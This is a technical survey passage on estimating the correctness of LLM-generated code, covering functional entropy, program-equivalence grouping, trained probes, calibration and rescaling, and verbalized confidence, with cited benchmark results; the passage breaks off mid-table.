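Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 for question answering, is the entropy over groups of answers that mean the same. Functional entropy is the version for code. The model first writes several programs for the same request, at a temperature above zero so that they can differ. A comparison procedure then puts programs that behave alike into the same group. The share of programs in a group $C$ is an estimate of that behaviour's probability $P(C)$, and the functional entropy is

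$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{C} P(C) \ln P(C).$$

It is zero if all the programs behave alike. Ten programs with ten different behaviours have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

Ten samples of the averaging function, nine with `>` and one with `>=`, have the familiar 0.33 nats, whatever their variable names.

Bouchard and colleagues derive two simpler scores from the same groups. One is the number of groups. The other, the functional equivalence rate, is the share of samples that behave like the program being scored. Unlike entropy, this rate can distinguish between competing answers. A program with `>` and one with `>=` would have the same functional entropy, because entropy describes the model's whole response to the request, but their equivalence rates would be about 0.9 and 0.1.

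### Behaviour and wording

Whole-program entropy can be split exactly into a part for behaviour and a part for wording. Let $Y$ be the program and $B$ its behaviour. The text of a program determines what it does, so once $Y$ is known, $B$ adds no uncertainty, and $H(Y, B \mid x) = H(Y \mid x)$. The chain rule for entropy also gives $H(Y, B \mid x) = H(B \mid x) + H(Y \mid B, x)$. Therefore

$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{H(B \mid x)}_{\text{behaviour}} + \underbrace{\sum_{b} P(b \mid x)\, H(Y \mid B = b, x)}_{\text{wording}}.$$

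The second term is the average entropy among programs that do the same thing.

For the averaging function, the total entropy is 1.79 nats: 1.09 from the variable name, 0.33 from the comparison and 0.38 from the 38 nearly certain tokens together. If only the comparison affects behaviour, and its probabilities are the same whichever name comes first, the total splits into 0.33 nats for behaviour and 1.47 for wording (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Behaviour then accounts for 18% of the entropy. In a 400-token program with the same two uncertain positions, it would account for 6%, because each extra nearly certain token adds a little wording entropy.

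Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sampled 12 programs per problem from seven open models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. They correlated both kinds of entropy with the average share of hidden tests passed. For entropy over program texts, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to +0.27, and for three models it was positive when it should have been negative. For entropy over behaviours, it was between −0.60 and −0.74 for every model. This is strong evidence that differences in wording obscure the useful part of the signal.

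Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability the model gave it. This changed the correlations by less than 0.01 compared with counting samples. Functional entropy therefore works with models whose providers do not disclose token probabilities.

### Deciding which programs behave alike

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same on all inputs, so every method of grouping programs by behavior is an approximation. Grouping programs that behave differently makes the entropy too low and the model look too confident, while separating equivalent programs makes the entropy too high.

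Symbolic execution comes closest to a proof. It runs a program on symbols that stand for any input and records, for each path through the code, the condition for taking that path and the result. Applied to the averaging function, it could show that the two versions differ when a reading equals the limit, even if nobody had thought to test that case.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, grouped five programs per LiveCodeBench problem this way. They gave the tool ten seconds to compare each pair and treated the two programs as equivalent if it found no difference, which makes complicated programs more likely to be grouped together. On easy problems, the correlation between GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's uncertainty and the share of tests passed was −0.56, or −0.51 when every sample counted equally. For CodeGen-6B, a weaker model,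 the figures were −0.24 and −0.31.

Their formula sums −log *p* over the groups without weighting each term by *p*, so it is not quite an entropy. In one example, CodeGen wrote three different wrong programs, one of which had 99.95% of the probability. The formula gives 7.4, while the usual entropy would be 0.005 nats, close to complete certainty. Counting the samples equally avoids this low value, because three programs in three groups then have the highest possible entropy.

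Sharma and David also tested a rule that withholds a program when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests, and removed some of the incorrect programs to make the data more balanced. The rule made the right decision in 81.2% of cases, compared with 36.5% for a threshold on the model's own probability. In 17.5% of cases it withheld a correct program.

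The reported rate of wrong programs accepted is 0.01%. This can hardly be a percentage, because a single program out of LiveCodeBench's 831 would already be 0.12%. It is probably a fraction, meaning 1%, since the three shares would then add up to nearly 100%. A 1% rate would still be a good result, but "near zero" overstates it.

Running the programs on test inputs is simpler. Wei and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B write the tests, then grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. The method needs only inputs, not correct answers. On each of four models, it gave a stronger correlation than symbolic execution, code embeddings, a measure of structural similarity or a language-inference model. Symbolic execution did poorly partly because the tool explored inputs the task ruled out, such as negative list lengths, and often ran out of time.

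Test inputs reveal only the differences they trigger. If no input to the averaging function contains a reading equal to the limit, the versions using `>` and `>=` end up in one group and the entropy falls to zero.

Exact matching can also be too strict. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* points out that one program may be right in general but miss a few edge cases, while another handles the edge cases but crashes on everything else. *Code-MUE* (2026) therefore links programs with equal or similar behaviour in a graph and computes an entropy for the graph.

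*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) measures the distance between two groups of programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, counting an input partially when both crash. The score that did better on most models is the average distance between the program shown to the user and the other samples. With ten programs and ten inputs per problem, it had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 on LiveCodeBench for four models, including 0.825 for Claude Opus 4.5. With three programs and three inputs, it still reached 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini.

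The test inputs in that experiment were variations on the benchmark's own tests, which a user would not have. When the researchers generated inputs without those tests, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The main comparison also leaves out ordinary entropy over the same groups, so it is unclear how much the distances add. For rare bugs, the distances may even be harmful. If one input in ten contains a reading equal to the limit, the two averaging functions are 0.1 apart. If only one program in ten behaves differently from the faulty version, the faulty version's uncertainty is just 0.01.

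### Language models as judges

Some code can't be run, for instance because it depends on a private database. The first methods for comparing programs without running them used natural-language inference (NLI) models, an approach borrowed from question answering. An NLI model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.

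Grouping programs with an NLI model fails because two solutions to the same problem share most of their text and apparent topic, and a small NLI model trained on sentences does not capture the effect of a changed operator. Bouchard and colleagues found that on Python and SQL, the NLI model put all the programs in a single group for more than 80% of requests, which makes the entropy zero whether the code is right or wrong. The resulting AUROC was 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL, 0.48 to 0.56 on Java and 0.50 to 0.53 on Python, apart from 0.74 for one model.

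The NLI model's probability that two programs do not contradict each other still reached about 0.70 on Python when used as a continuous score. Much of the loss in performance came from converting that probability to a yes-or-no decision.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) found that NLI models make the opposite mistake on ordinary text, separating answers that state the same fact at different lengths. Replacing only the comparison step in each method with a purpose-built model improved results in 120 of 126 settings. For text as well as code, the choice of comparison seems to matter more than the choice of entropy formula.

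Bouchard and colleagues replaced the NLI model with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it whether two pieces of code would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. The first program starts a group. Gemini compares each later program with one representative of every existing group, and a program that matches none of them starts a new group.

### Results in Python, Java and SQL

The test used 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python from LiveCodeBench, 386 in Java from MultiPL-E and 270 in SQL from LiveSQLBench. Five models each wrote one program by greedy decoding and ten more at temperature 1. The task was to predict whether the greedy program was correct.

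The table compares the AUROC of functional entropy with that of two single-program scores: length-normalized probability, which uses every token, and minimum token negentropy, which uses only the most uncertain one.

| Language and score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Python:** length-normalized probability | 0.691 | 0.580 | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.729 |
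| Minimum token negentropy | 0.766 | 0.770 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.768 |
| Functional entropy | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| **Java:** length-normalized probability | 0.551 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.652 | 0.644 | 0.674 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Functional entropy | 0.628 | 0.662 | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.686 |
| **SQL:** length-normalized probability | 0.554 | 0.529 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 0.646 |
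| Minimum token negentropy | 0.654 | 0.623 | 0.712 | 0.687 | 0.706 |
| Functional entropy | 0.674 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.840 | 0.775 |

Functional entropy beat the better single-program score in 14 of the 15 combinations. The average gain was about 0.08 on Python and SQL but only 0.02 on Java. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's fixed boilerplate makes the samples less varied.

Of all the methods tested, one of the three scores based on functional equivalence had the best AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations. Functional entropy itself came first in only three, once in a tie, though the differences among the three scores were usually tiny. Counting the groups worked about as well as computing their entropy.

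In the other four combinations, token probability did best once, structural similarity once, and asking the model whether its program was correct twice. On SQL, the probability that GPT-4o assigned to the answer "True" had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the best equivalence score.

For two models writing SQL, averaged token scores predicted correctness little better than chance. Length-normalized probability had an AUROC of 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the average gap between the two most likely tokens did no better. Both models solved 45% of the problems, but their average confidence was more than 50 percentage points too high. SQL's strict syntax may make most tokens easy to predict in wrong queries as well as right ones. The problem was mainly the averaging, since the score of the most uncertain token predicted correctness somewhat better, with AUROCs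 of 0.65 and 0.62.

LiveSQLBench is also the smallest of the three sets. GPT-4o-mini's 0.84, the highest figure on SQL, rests on fewer than 60 correct queries.

Functional entropy was not always well calibrated, even when it ranked programs well. On Python, the published Brier scores and pass rates imply skill scores of 0.19 to 0.39 for four of the models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 91% of the problems, the skill score is about −0.3, so predicting 91% every time would have given a better Brier score. On Java, no model's skill score exceeds 0.01. Functional entropy should therefore be rescaled before it is used as a probability.

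### The judge's errors and the cost

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running the grouped programs, using the strongest and weakest models for each language. On Python, all the programs gave the same outputs in 96% of groups with more than one member. On SQL the figures were 97% and 93%, but this check was weaker because the benchmark reports only whether a query passed, so two queries that failed in different ways still counted as agreeing.

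Separating equivalent programs was a more common mistake. Of the Python programs that behaved identically in tests, the judge left 10% to 18% outside the main group. For correct SQL queries, the figure was 42% to 45%. These are upper limits, since some of those programs may differ on untested inputs.

The researchers call these errors conservative because they make the model look less certain than it is. But they can still change the ranking. If the judge wrongly puts two of ten equivalent programs in a separate group, the entropy is 0.50 nats, higher than the 0.33 for the faulty averaging function.

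Replacing the judge changed the results moderately. AUROC stayed within 0.02 of the original in every setting with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and fell by up to 0.07 with GPT-4o-mini.

A larger discrepancy remains unexplained. He, Sharma and David also ran semantic entropy with a language model as judge on LiveCodeBench, and got an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, where Bouchard and colleagues got 0.86. The experiments used different temperatures, 0.6 and 1, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the same model's AUROC with distance-based scores changed by less than 0.08 between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

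Sampling usually accounts for most of the cost. With GPT-4o, one Python program cost $0.004 on average and ten more cost $0.036, while judging them added $0.002 to $0.010. On SQL, where prompts are long, ten more samples cost $0.41 and judging cost at most $0.016. With a cheap generator, judging can cost more than sampling. Ten Python samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.005, and judging them cost $0.01 to $0.05.

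Using five extra samples instead of ten halves the compute needed for sampling and reduces the maximum number of comparisons from 55 to 15. In most settings, AUROC dropped by only 0.01 to 0.02. Rakasi and colleagues try to avoid sampling altogether by training probes to predict, from a single internal state, whether functional entropy will be high. Functional entropy also gives only one score for the whole program, so finding the faulty line requires comparing the samples in more detail or using a separate estimator.

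### When every sample is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that functional entropy depends on the sizes of the groups, regardless of which group is correct. For the averaging function, nine programs in ten contain the same bug, yet the functional entropy is only 0.33 nats, the same as if nine in ten were correct. More samples do not help, since they only estimate the same probabilities more accurately. If the model gave `>` a probability of 0.99, all ten samples would agree about 90% of the time.

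Wei and colleagues sampled six programs per problem on the easy part of LiveCodeBench and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. In 31% of those problems for GLM4-9B, and 49% for Qwen3-8B, five or six programs shared the same wrong behaviour. At least for models of this size, it is unsafe to assume that wrong programs will behave differently from one another.

Voting can also select a repeated error when the model is visibly uncertain. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang et al., 2025) describes a contest problem on which GPT-4o produced correct behavior with probability 0.07 and one particular bug with probability 0.23. Functional entropy would be high here, which would be a useful warning, but choosing from the largest group would select the bug.

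One response is to sample from several models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Wei and colleagues average the models' probabilities for each behaviour and take the entropy of the result. For $L$ models,

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H(p_\ell) + \mathrm{JSD}(p_1, \dots, p_L).$$

The first term is the average functional entropy of the individual models. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures disagreement between them. Malinin and Gales use the same split, but for tokens instead of behaviours.

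When three of the six programs came from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with a large wrong group fell to 6%. The correlation with correctness also improved, from −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone to −0.74 for the pair. However, GLM4-9B alone also had a correlation of −0.74, so much of this gain may come from adding a model whose uncertainty was more informative. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B is better evidence that mixing models helps, because the pair reached −0.71, compared with −0.60 and −0.67 for the two models separately. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B brought no clear gain.

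The benefit was larger when the system could decline to answer. Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that it accepted at most 5% of failing cases, and measured how many passing cases it accepted:

| Main model | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 41% | 60% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because with two models the chosen program can come from either. For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B alone, the acceptance rate almost exactly doubles when the limit rises from 5% to 10%. This is probably because more than 10% of the failing cases had zero entropy, so no threshold could separate them from unanimous correct answers.

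Different models can share mistakes too, so Dai and colleagues change the problem instead of the model. In their contest example, the program must replace each "?" in a string with a letter so that a second string appears inside it, in order but possibly with gaps. Their tool has the model write solutions to two related problems. The first is to find every valid completion, and the second is to work backwards from a completion to the strings it could have come from. If independently written solutions to the two problems agree, the tool uses them to check the candidate programs for the original problem. The reverse problem needs a different algorithm, so the two solutions are unlikely to contain matching bugs. In tests with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method raised the probability that the chosen program was correct by 16% over other checks. The tool sometimes identified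 correct solutions that the model wrote only 7% of the time.

### Ambiguous requests

An ambiguous request raises functional entropy too. If a user asks for the readings "over the limit", the programs a model writes might split evenly between `>` and `>=`, which gives 0.69 nats, and a stronger model's programs might split just as evenly. The remedy is to ask the user which one they meant.

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting 1,304 programming tasks so that each had more than one plausible meaning. For example, "filtered by" a threshold can mean keeping the values above it or the values below it. They sampled five programs per task and measured the share of program pairs that got different test results. For the averaging function, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, this share would be 18%.

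| Model, on tasks based on HumanEval | Clear request | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 | 17% | 21% |

Each pair of requests concerns the same task, so the increase comes from the wording. Asking the models directly whether a request was ambiguous worked badly, because about half of the requests they flagged were clear.

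*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that samples 20 programs, groups them by output and rewrites the request to favour the behaviour that fits the request's own examples. On HumanEval+, the tool reduced GPT-4o's functional entropy from 0.21 to 0.03 and raised its pass rate from 82% to 88%. The fall in entropy is partly by design, because the tool keeps only rewrites that lower it. Aiming only to match the examples improved the pass rate by 4.2%, compared with 0.9% when the tool aimed only to reduce entropy, so lower entropy was not the main reason for the better code.

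Functional entropy can also be zero when a request is ambiguous. One request was to remove "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once or keeping the first copy of each. An example in the request showed that the first meaning was intended, but all 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs followed the second, so the functional entropy was zero even though every program was wrong.

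Other tasks are clear but accept several outputs. In the string problem that Dai and colleagues describe, "aa" and "ab" can both be valid completions of "??". Correct programs can therefore fall into different groups, which raises the entropy even though none of them is wrong. He, Sharma and David had the same problem on BigCodeBench, so they grouped programs by which of the task's conditions they satisfied instead of by exact output, but the AUROC was still only 0.67.

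Sharma and David tried to separate a model's lack of knowledge from variation among valid answers. They appended the model's first answer to the prompt, asked again and measured how strongly the second answer depended on the first. They reasoned that if a model knows how to do the task, seeing one answer should not influence the next, even if several are valid. On easy problems, this measure correlated with correctness at only −0.22, compared with −0.56 for their entropy-based score. They suspect that the contest problems were too precisely worded for the distinction to matter, and they did not test the measure on ambiguous requests.

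## The case for training a separate estimator of error

Sampling more programs from a model cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. An estimator trained on labelled mistakes might detect it, because it can learn that a certain kind of code usually fails even when the model assigns it high probability.

A language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. In the averaging function, a probability of 0.9 for `>` therefore means that `>` is a likely continuation, not that the function will return the right average. The argument for training a separate estimator is that a probability that wasn't trained to measure correctness is unlikely to measure it well.

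Early results fit this account. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI code model from 2021, was well calibrated at predicting the next token of existing code. They then tested Codex, GPT-3.5 and CodeGen2 on writing short functions, completing lines in 50 open-source Python projects and repairing one-line bugs. The raw scores for whole outputs were well calibrated only when a completed line had to match the original text exactly to count as correct, a criterion close to the training objective. When outputs had to pass tests instead, the best raw scores were only slightly better than a constant forecast, and many were far worse. GPT-3.5's average token probability on completed lines had a Brier skill score of −0.87, where 0 matches the constant forecast.

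### Labels from the smallest repair

A trained estimator needs examples of code with the mistakes marked. Tests show only that a program fails, not where the mistake is, and comparing the program with a reference solution would mark every difference in naming or style as an error. Gros and Devanbu therefore locate mistakes by looking for the smallest change that makes a failing program pass.

The researchers collected 1,775 Python problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, whose problems come from popular GitHub projects. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B each generated one solution per problem. The researchers then had two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, try to repair each failed solution with as few changes as possible. They gave these models information the original model didn't have, such as the failing tests and, where one existed, a correct solution. Of the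 repairs that passed every test, they kept the one with the fewest changed lines.

The labels come from comparing the two versions. A token is correct if the repair leaves it unchanged and inserts nothing directly before it. A line or program is correct if all its tokens are. For the averaging function, the smallest repair replaces `>` with `>=`. The `>` token, its line and the whole program are therefore wrong, and the other 39 tokens are correct. The variable name `kept` counts as correct, however uncertain the model was about it.

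Most repairs were much larger than this. For GPT-4o's HumanEval+ failures, a model's repairs changed 7.5 tokens on average, or 16% of the program. On LiveCodeBench they changed 97 tokens, or 46%. When no repair worked, the researchers compared the program with the reference solution. They discarded the 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failures that had neither a working repair nor a reference solution. Nearly all of these came from LiveCodeBench, so the data underrepresent programs that are hard to fix.

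### How the probe works

The probe takes its input from a second language model that reads the finished code and stays fixed during training. At every layer, this model produces a long vector of numbers for each token. The probe takes the vector $h_i$ from the middle layer and reduces it to 32 numbers, $z_i = W h_i$. To score a set of tokens $S$, such as a line, it takes the largest value in each of the 32 positions and converts the result to a probability:

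$$P(S \text{ is correct}) = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \max_{i \in S} z_i + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $w$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error on tokens, lines and whole programs at once. Taking the maximum suits the labels because one bad token makes a line wrong, and with the maximum, one suspicious token can lower the line's score.

Gros and Devanbu built their probes on the activations of two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o's activations are not public, so both probes for GPT-4o judge its code from a Qwen model's activations. Only the 7B probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B uses the activations of the model that wrote the code. Among the layers they tried, the last usually gave the worst results. They note that the top layers focus on predicting the next token, so this result gives some support to the idea that predicting a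 token and judging it are different tasks.

### Results on familiar kinds of code

The researchers compared the probes with three other methods. The first used the lowest token probability in each line. The second sampled five more programs at a temperature of 0.8, measured how many kept each token of the original, and averaged the results over each line. The third prompted the model to reason about its code and state a probability for every line.

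The table gives the results for lines. The researchers trained each probe on four fifths of the data, drawn from all four problem sets, and tested it on the rest.

| Method | Skill, GPT-4o | Skill after rescaling | AUROC | Skill, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Skill after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 | −1.18 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Repeated sampling | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
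| Asking the model | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 | −0.72 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.5B probe | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 7B probe | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The probes had the best skill scores and AUROC for both models. They were the only methods with clearly positive skill before rescaling, partly because no other method had already trained on correctness labels. After rescaling, the 7B probe had a modest lead over asking GPT-4o, at 0.22 against 0.17. The lead was much larger for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and Gros and Devanbu suspect that this model's mistakes were more frequent and perhaps more obvious.

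Encouragingly, a reader with 0.5 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 7 billion. A model far too weak to solve most of these problems can apparently still help judge the code of a much stronger one. The researchers chose their design without keeping a separate test set, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Platt scaling replaces the raw confidence $p$ with $q = \sigma(a \ln p + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted. When $a$ is positive, a higher $p$ always gives a higher $q$, so AUROC does not change. If $p$ contains almost no information about correctness, the best fit makes $a$ nearly zero and every confidence ends up near the base rate, as happened with GPT-4o's token probabilities. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse".

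A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows why the calibration error then looks excellent. Put all items with the same confidence $c_k$ in one group, and let $n_k$ be the group's size and $o_k$ the share of it that is correct. With a base rate of $r$, the skill score is

$$\mathrm{BSS} = \frac{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - r)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - o_k)^2}{r(1-r)}.$$

The first sum measures how much success rates differ between the groups, and the second measures miscalibration. Rescaling can reduce the second sum to zero, but it cannot increase the differences in success rates.

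Suppose that a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 500 lines and 0.85 to another 500. In the first group, 72% of the lines are correct, and in the second, 68% are. The ECE is 0.20 and the skill score is −0.19. A perfect rescaling changes the confidences to 0.72 and 0.68, and the ECE falls to zero. The skill score rises only to 0.002 because the two groups are about equally accurate, so a reviewer still has almost no reason to treat them differently.

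An unadjusted Brier score can hide the same collapse. When Rathnasuriya and Yang rescaled CodeLlama's average token probability on BigCodeBench, its Brier score improved from 0.856 to 0.061, but its skill score was only 0.001.

The fitted curve may not suit other tasks either. When Spiess and colleagues fitted one to the product of token probabilities for completed lines and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score was −1.28, compared with 0.12 for a curve fitted to the functions themselves. But a curve for one set of short functions worked nearly as well on another set. They also found that rescaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to give any positive skill.

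### Unfamiliar code

The case for probes is weaker when the code they judge is unlike their training data. Gros and Devanbu trained probes on three problem sets and tested them on the fourth. The table shows line-level skill scores after rescaling on the new set, using the better of the two probes in each row.

| Model and problem set | Probe | Repeated sampling | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
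| **GPT-4o:** HumanEval+ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| MBPP+ | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| RepoCod | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:** HumanEval+ | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| MBPP+ | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| RepoCod | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

On GPT-4o's code, sampling beat the probes on all four sets. Without rescaling, the 7B probe did worse than a constant forecast on each of them. Gros and Devanbu say probes do worst on RepoCod, the most realistic set. This is true for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but for GPT-4o the lowest probe score was on HumanEval+, where only 24 programs were faulty.

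Another reason for the drop is that the earlier results pooled all four sets, which had very different error rates. According to the published counts, about 2% of GPT-4o's tokens needed editing on HumanEval+, 17% on MBPP+, 28% on LiveCodeBench and 49% on RepoCod. A forecaster that knew only which set a program came from, and gave every token that set's average error rate, would have a token-level skill score of about 0.06. The two probes reached 0.14 and 0.17 after rescaling, so recognising the set could account for over a third of their skill. Scoring each set separately removes this advantage.

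Sampling's good result on RepoCod also needs some caution. For 84 of the 149 GPT-4o failures there, the labels came from a comparison with the reference solution, which replaced 64% of the program on average. These labels count harmless differences in naming as errors, which is the problem the repairs were meant to avoid. Names also vary between samples, so sampling may partly predict differences in style. Another explanation, from Gros and Devanbu, is that the models trained on a lot of GitHub code and sampling is a good way to find out what they know about it.

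A probe trained only on GPT-4o's code also detected false statements in 1,200 ordinary-language answers with an AUROC of 0.72, but its skill score was just 0.07 even after a new rescaling.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested transfer with a simpler probe. They subtract the average activation for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones, then score a new program by how far its activations point in the resulting direction. The probe had to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, the best configuration was right 71% to 75% of the time for Mistral-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B. Accuracy fell to between 36% and 41% when the researchers derived the direction from MBPP+ instead, and to between 19% and 28%, about as good as guessing,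 when they used simple tasks written by a language model.

Transfer from MBPP+ to HumanEval worked much better. With one configuration, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy was 79%, higher than the 69% from a direction derived from HumanEval itself. Both sets contain short, self-contained functions, whereas BigCodeBench tasks call external libraries. A probe can apparently work on a new problem set if the code is similar enough, but users cannot reliably measure that similarity in advance.

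### What a probe may really detect

Each training pair used by Ribeiro and colleagues combined the benchmark's own correct solution with a language model's failed attempt. The two programs often differed in naming, length and structure as well as correctness, so a probe could learn any of these differences. To isolate the error, the researchers inserted small bugs into correct programs, for example by changing `==` to `!=`, and kept the altered programs that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction derived from these new pairs accurately separated the correct programs from the altered ones but did not help to choose among the original candidates. The earlier success may have depended partly on style, and artificial bugs may also be too unlike models' own mistakes.

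A probe, like a token score, can succeed by detecting hard problems. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained one on Qwen3-4B's activations at the last token of the request, before the model had written any code. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, it predicted whether the first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88, or 0.84 after adjusting for the length of the request. No bug existed yet, so the probe must have been estimating the chance that the model would fail. This estimate is useful for deciding which requests need more care, but it cannot show whether one solution to a request is better than another.

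Token probabilities contain much less of this information, at least in the models that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested. Scores based on the model's predictions before it began to write mostly had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that activations were more spread out for failing programs than for passing ones in many middle and later layers of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. They treat this finding as exploratory, and program length could partly explain it, because activations have more room to vary in longer programs.

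### Marking uncertain code without labels

A system can find doubtful parts of a program without labels. In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) drew 31 completions from a code model with 5 billion parameters and treated each as something the user might have wanted to write. Their system showed the most probable completion and marked the parts the user might want to change, choosing the marks that would be most useful on average across the samples.

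In the simplest version, a correct token is worth 1 point if unmarked and 0.7 if marked, since the user has to check it. A wrong token costs 1 point if unmarked and 0.3 if marked. If a share $q$ of the samples agree with a token, marking it is worthwhile when

$$0.7q - 0.3(1 - q) > q - (1 - q),$$

which means when $q$ is below 0.7. The full system also keeps the marks aligned with the program's syntax and adds a penalty for each separate place to edit.

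Johnson and colleagues tested the system on 45,000 examples in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked tokens that needed editing with the share of needed edits that were marked, was 72%. Marking tokens below a probability threshold scored 61% to 64%. One reason for the difference is that each token's probability is calculated as if everything before it were right. After an unlikely choice, the tokens that depend on it can therefore have high probabilities, but comparison with other samples shows that the whole passage is in doubt. The system beat the best simple rule by only about 1% on the usefulness score it was designed to maximise.

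The aim was to predict edits, and correctness meant matching the text the developer had written. In the averaging function, 40% of samples would agree on `kept` and 90% on `>`, so the simple rule would mark `kept`, which is harmless, and miss the bug at `>`. This is reasonable if the developer might prefer another name, but it would not help someone looking for errors.

### Asking the model how sure it is

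Asking a model to state the probability that its code is correct requires neither training nor access to the model's internals. But Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's stated probabilities had essentially no skill on any task, even after rescaling. They got better results by asking the model whether the code was correct and using the probability it assigned to the answer "True". After rescaling, that probability had a skill score of 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP, but zero for completed lines.

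Labelled examples in the prompt helped with lines too. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions and whether each had passed its tests. Random examples made no difference, but five chosen for similarity to the new case raised the skill score to 0.15. This supports the view that a good estimate of error needs labelled mistakes, although here the model learned from them without changing its parameters.

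GPT-4o's stated probabilities were much better on short problems. On HumanEval+, they had a line-level AUROC of 0.94 and a skill score of 0.37 without rescaling. HumanEval is old and widely used, so familiarity with its solutions may have helped. On RepoCod, the AUROC was 0.63 and the raw skill score was −0.98, so the method was least reliable on the code closest to everyday work.

A model's confidence may also depend on how the question presents the code. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Rathnasuriya and Yang told models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". The models tended to write code anyway. For example, OpenCoder was asked to test whether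 a number was the difference of two squares, but its code tested whether the number was the sum of two squares.

### How later training changes the probabilities

The argument that token probabilities predict text applies most directly to a base model, which has learned only from existing text. Developers then train it further with instruction tuning, which uses examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that pass a check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises research showing that base models are generally well calibrated at predicting the next token, and that this later training makes their calibration considerably worse.

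For code, Rathnasuriya and Yang compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on MBPP+:

| | OpenCoder, base | OpenCoder, tuned | DeepSeek-Coder, base | DeepSeek-Coder, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of average confidence | 0.523 | 0.509 | 0.439 | 0.565 |
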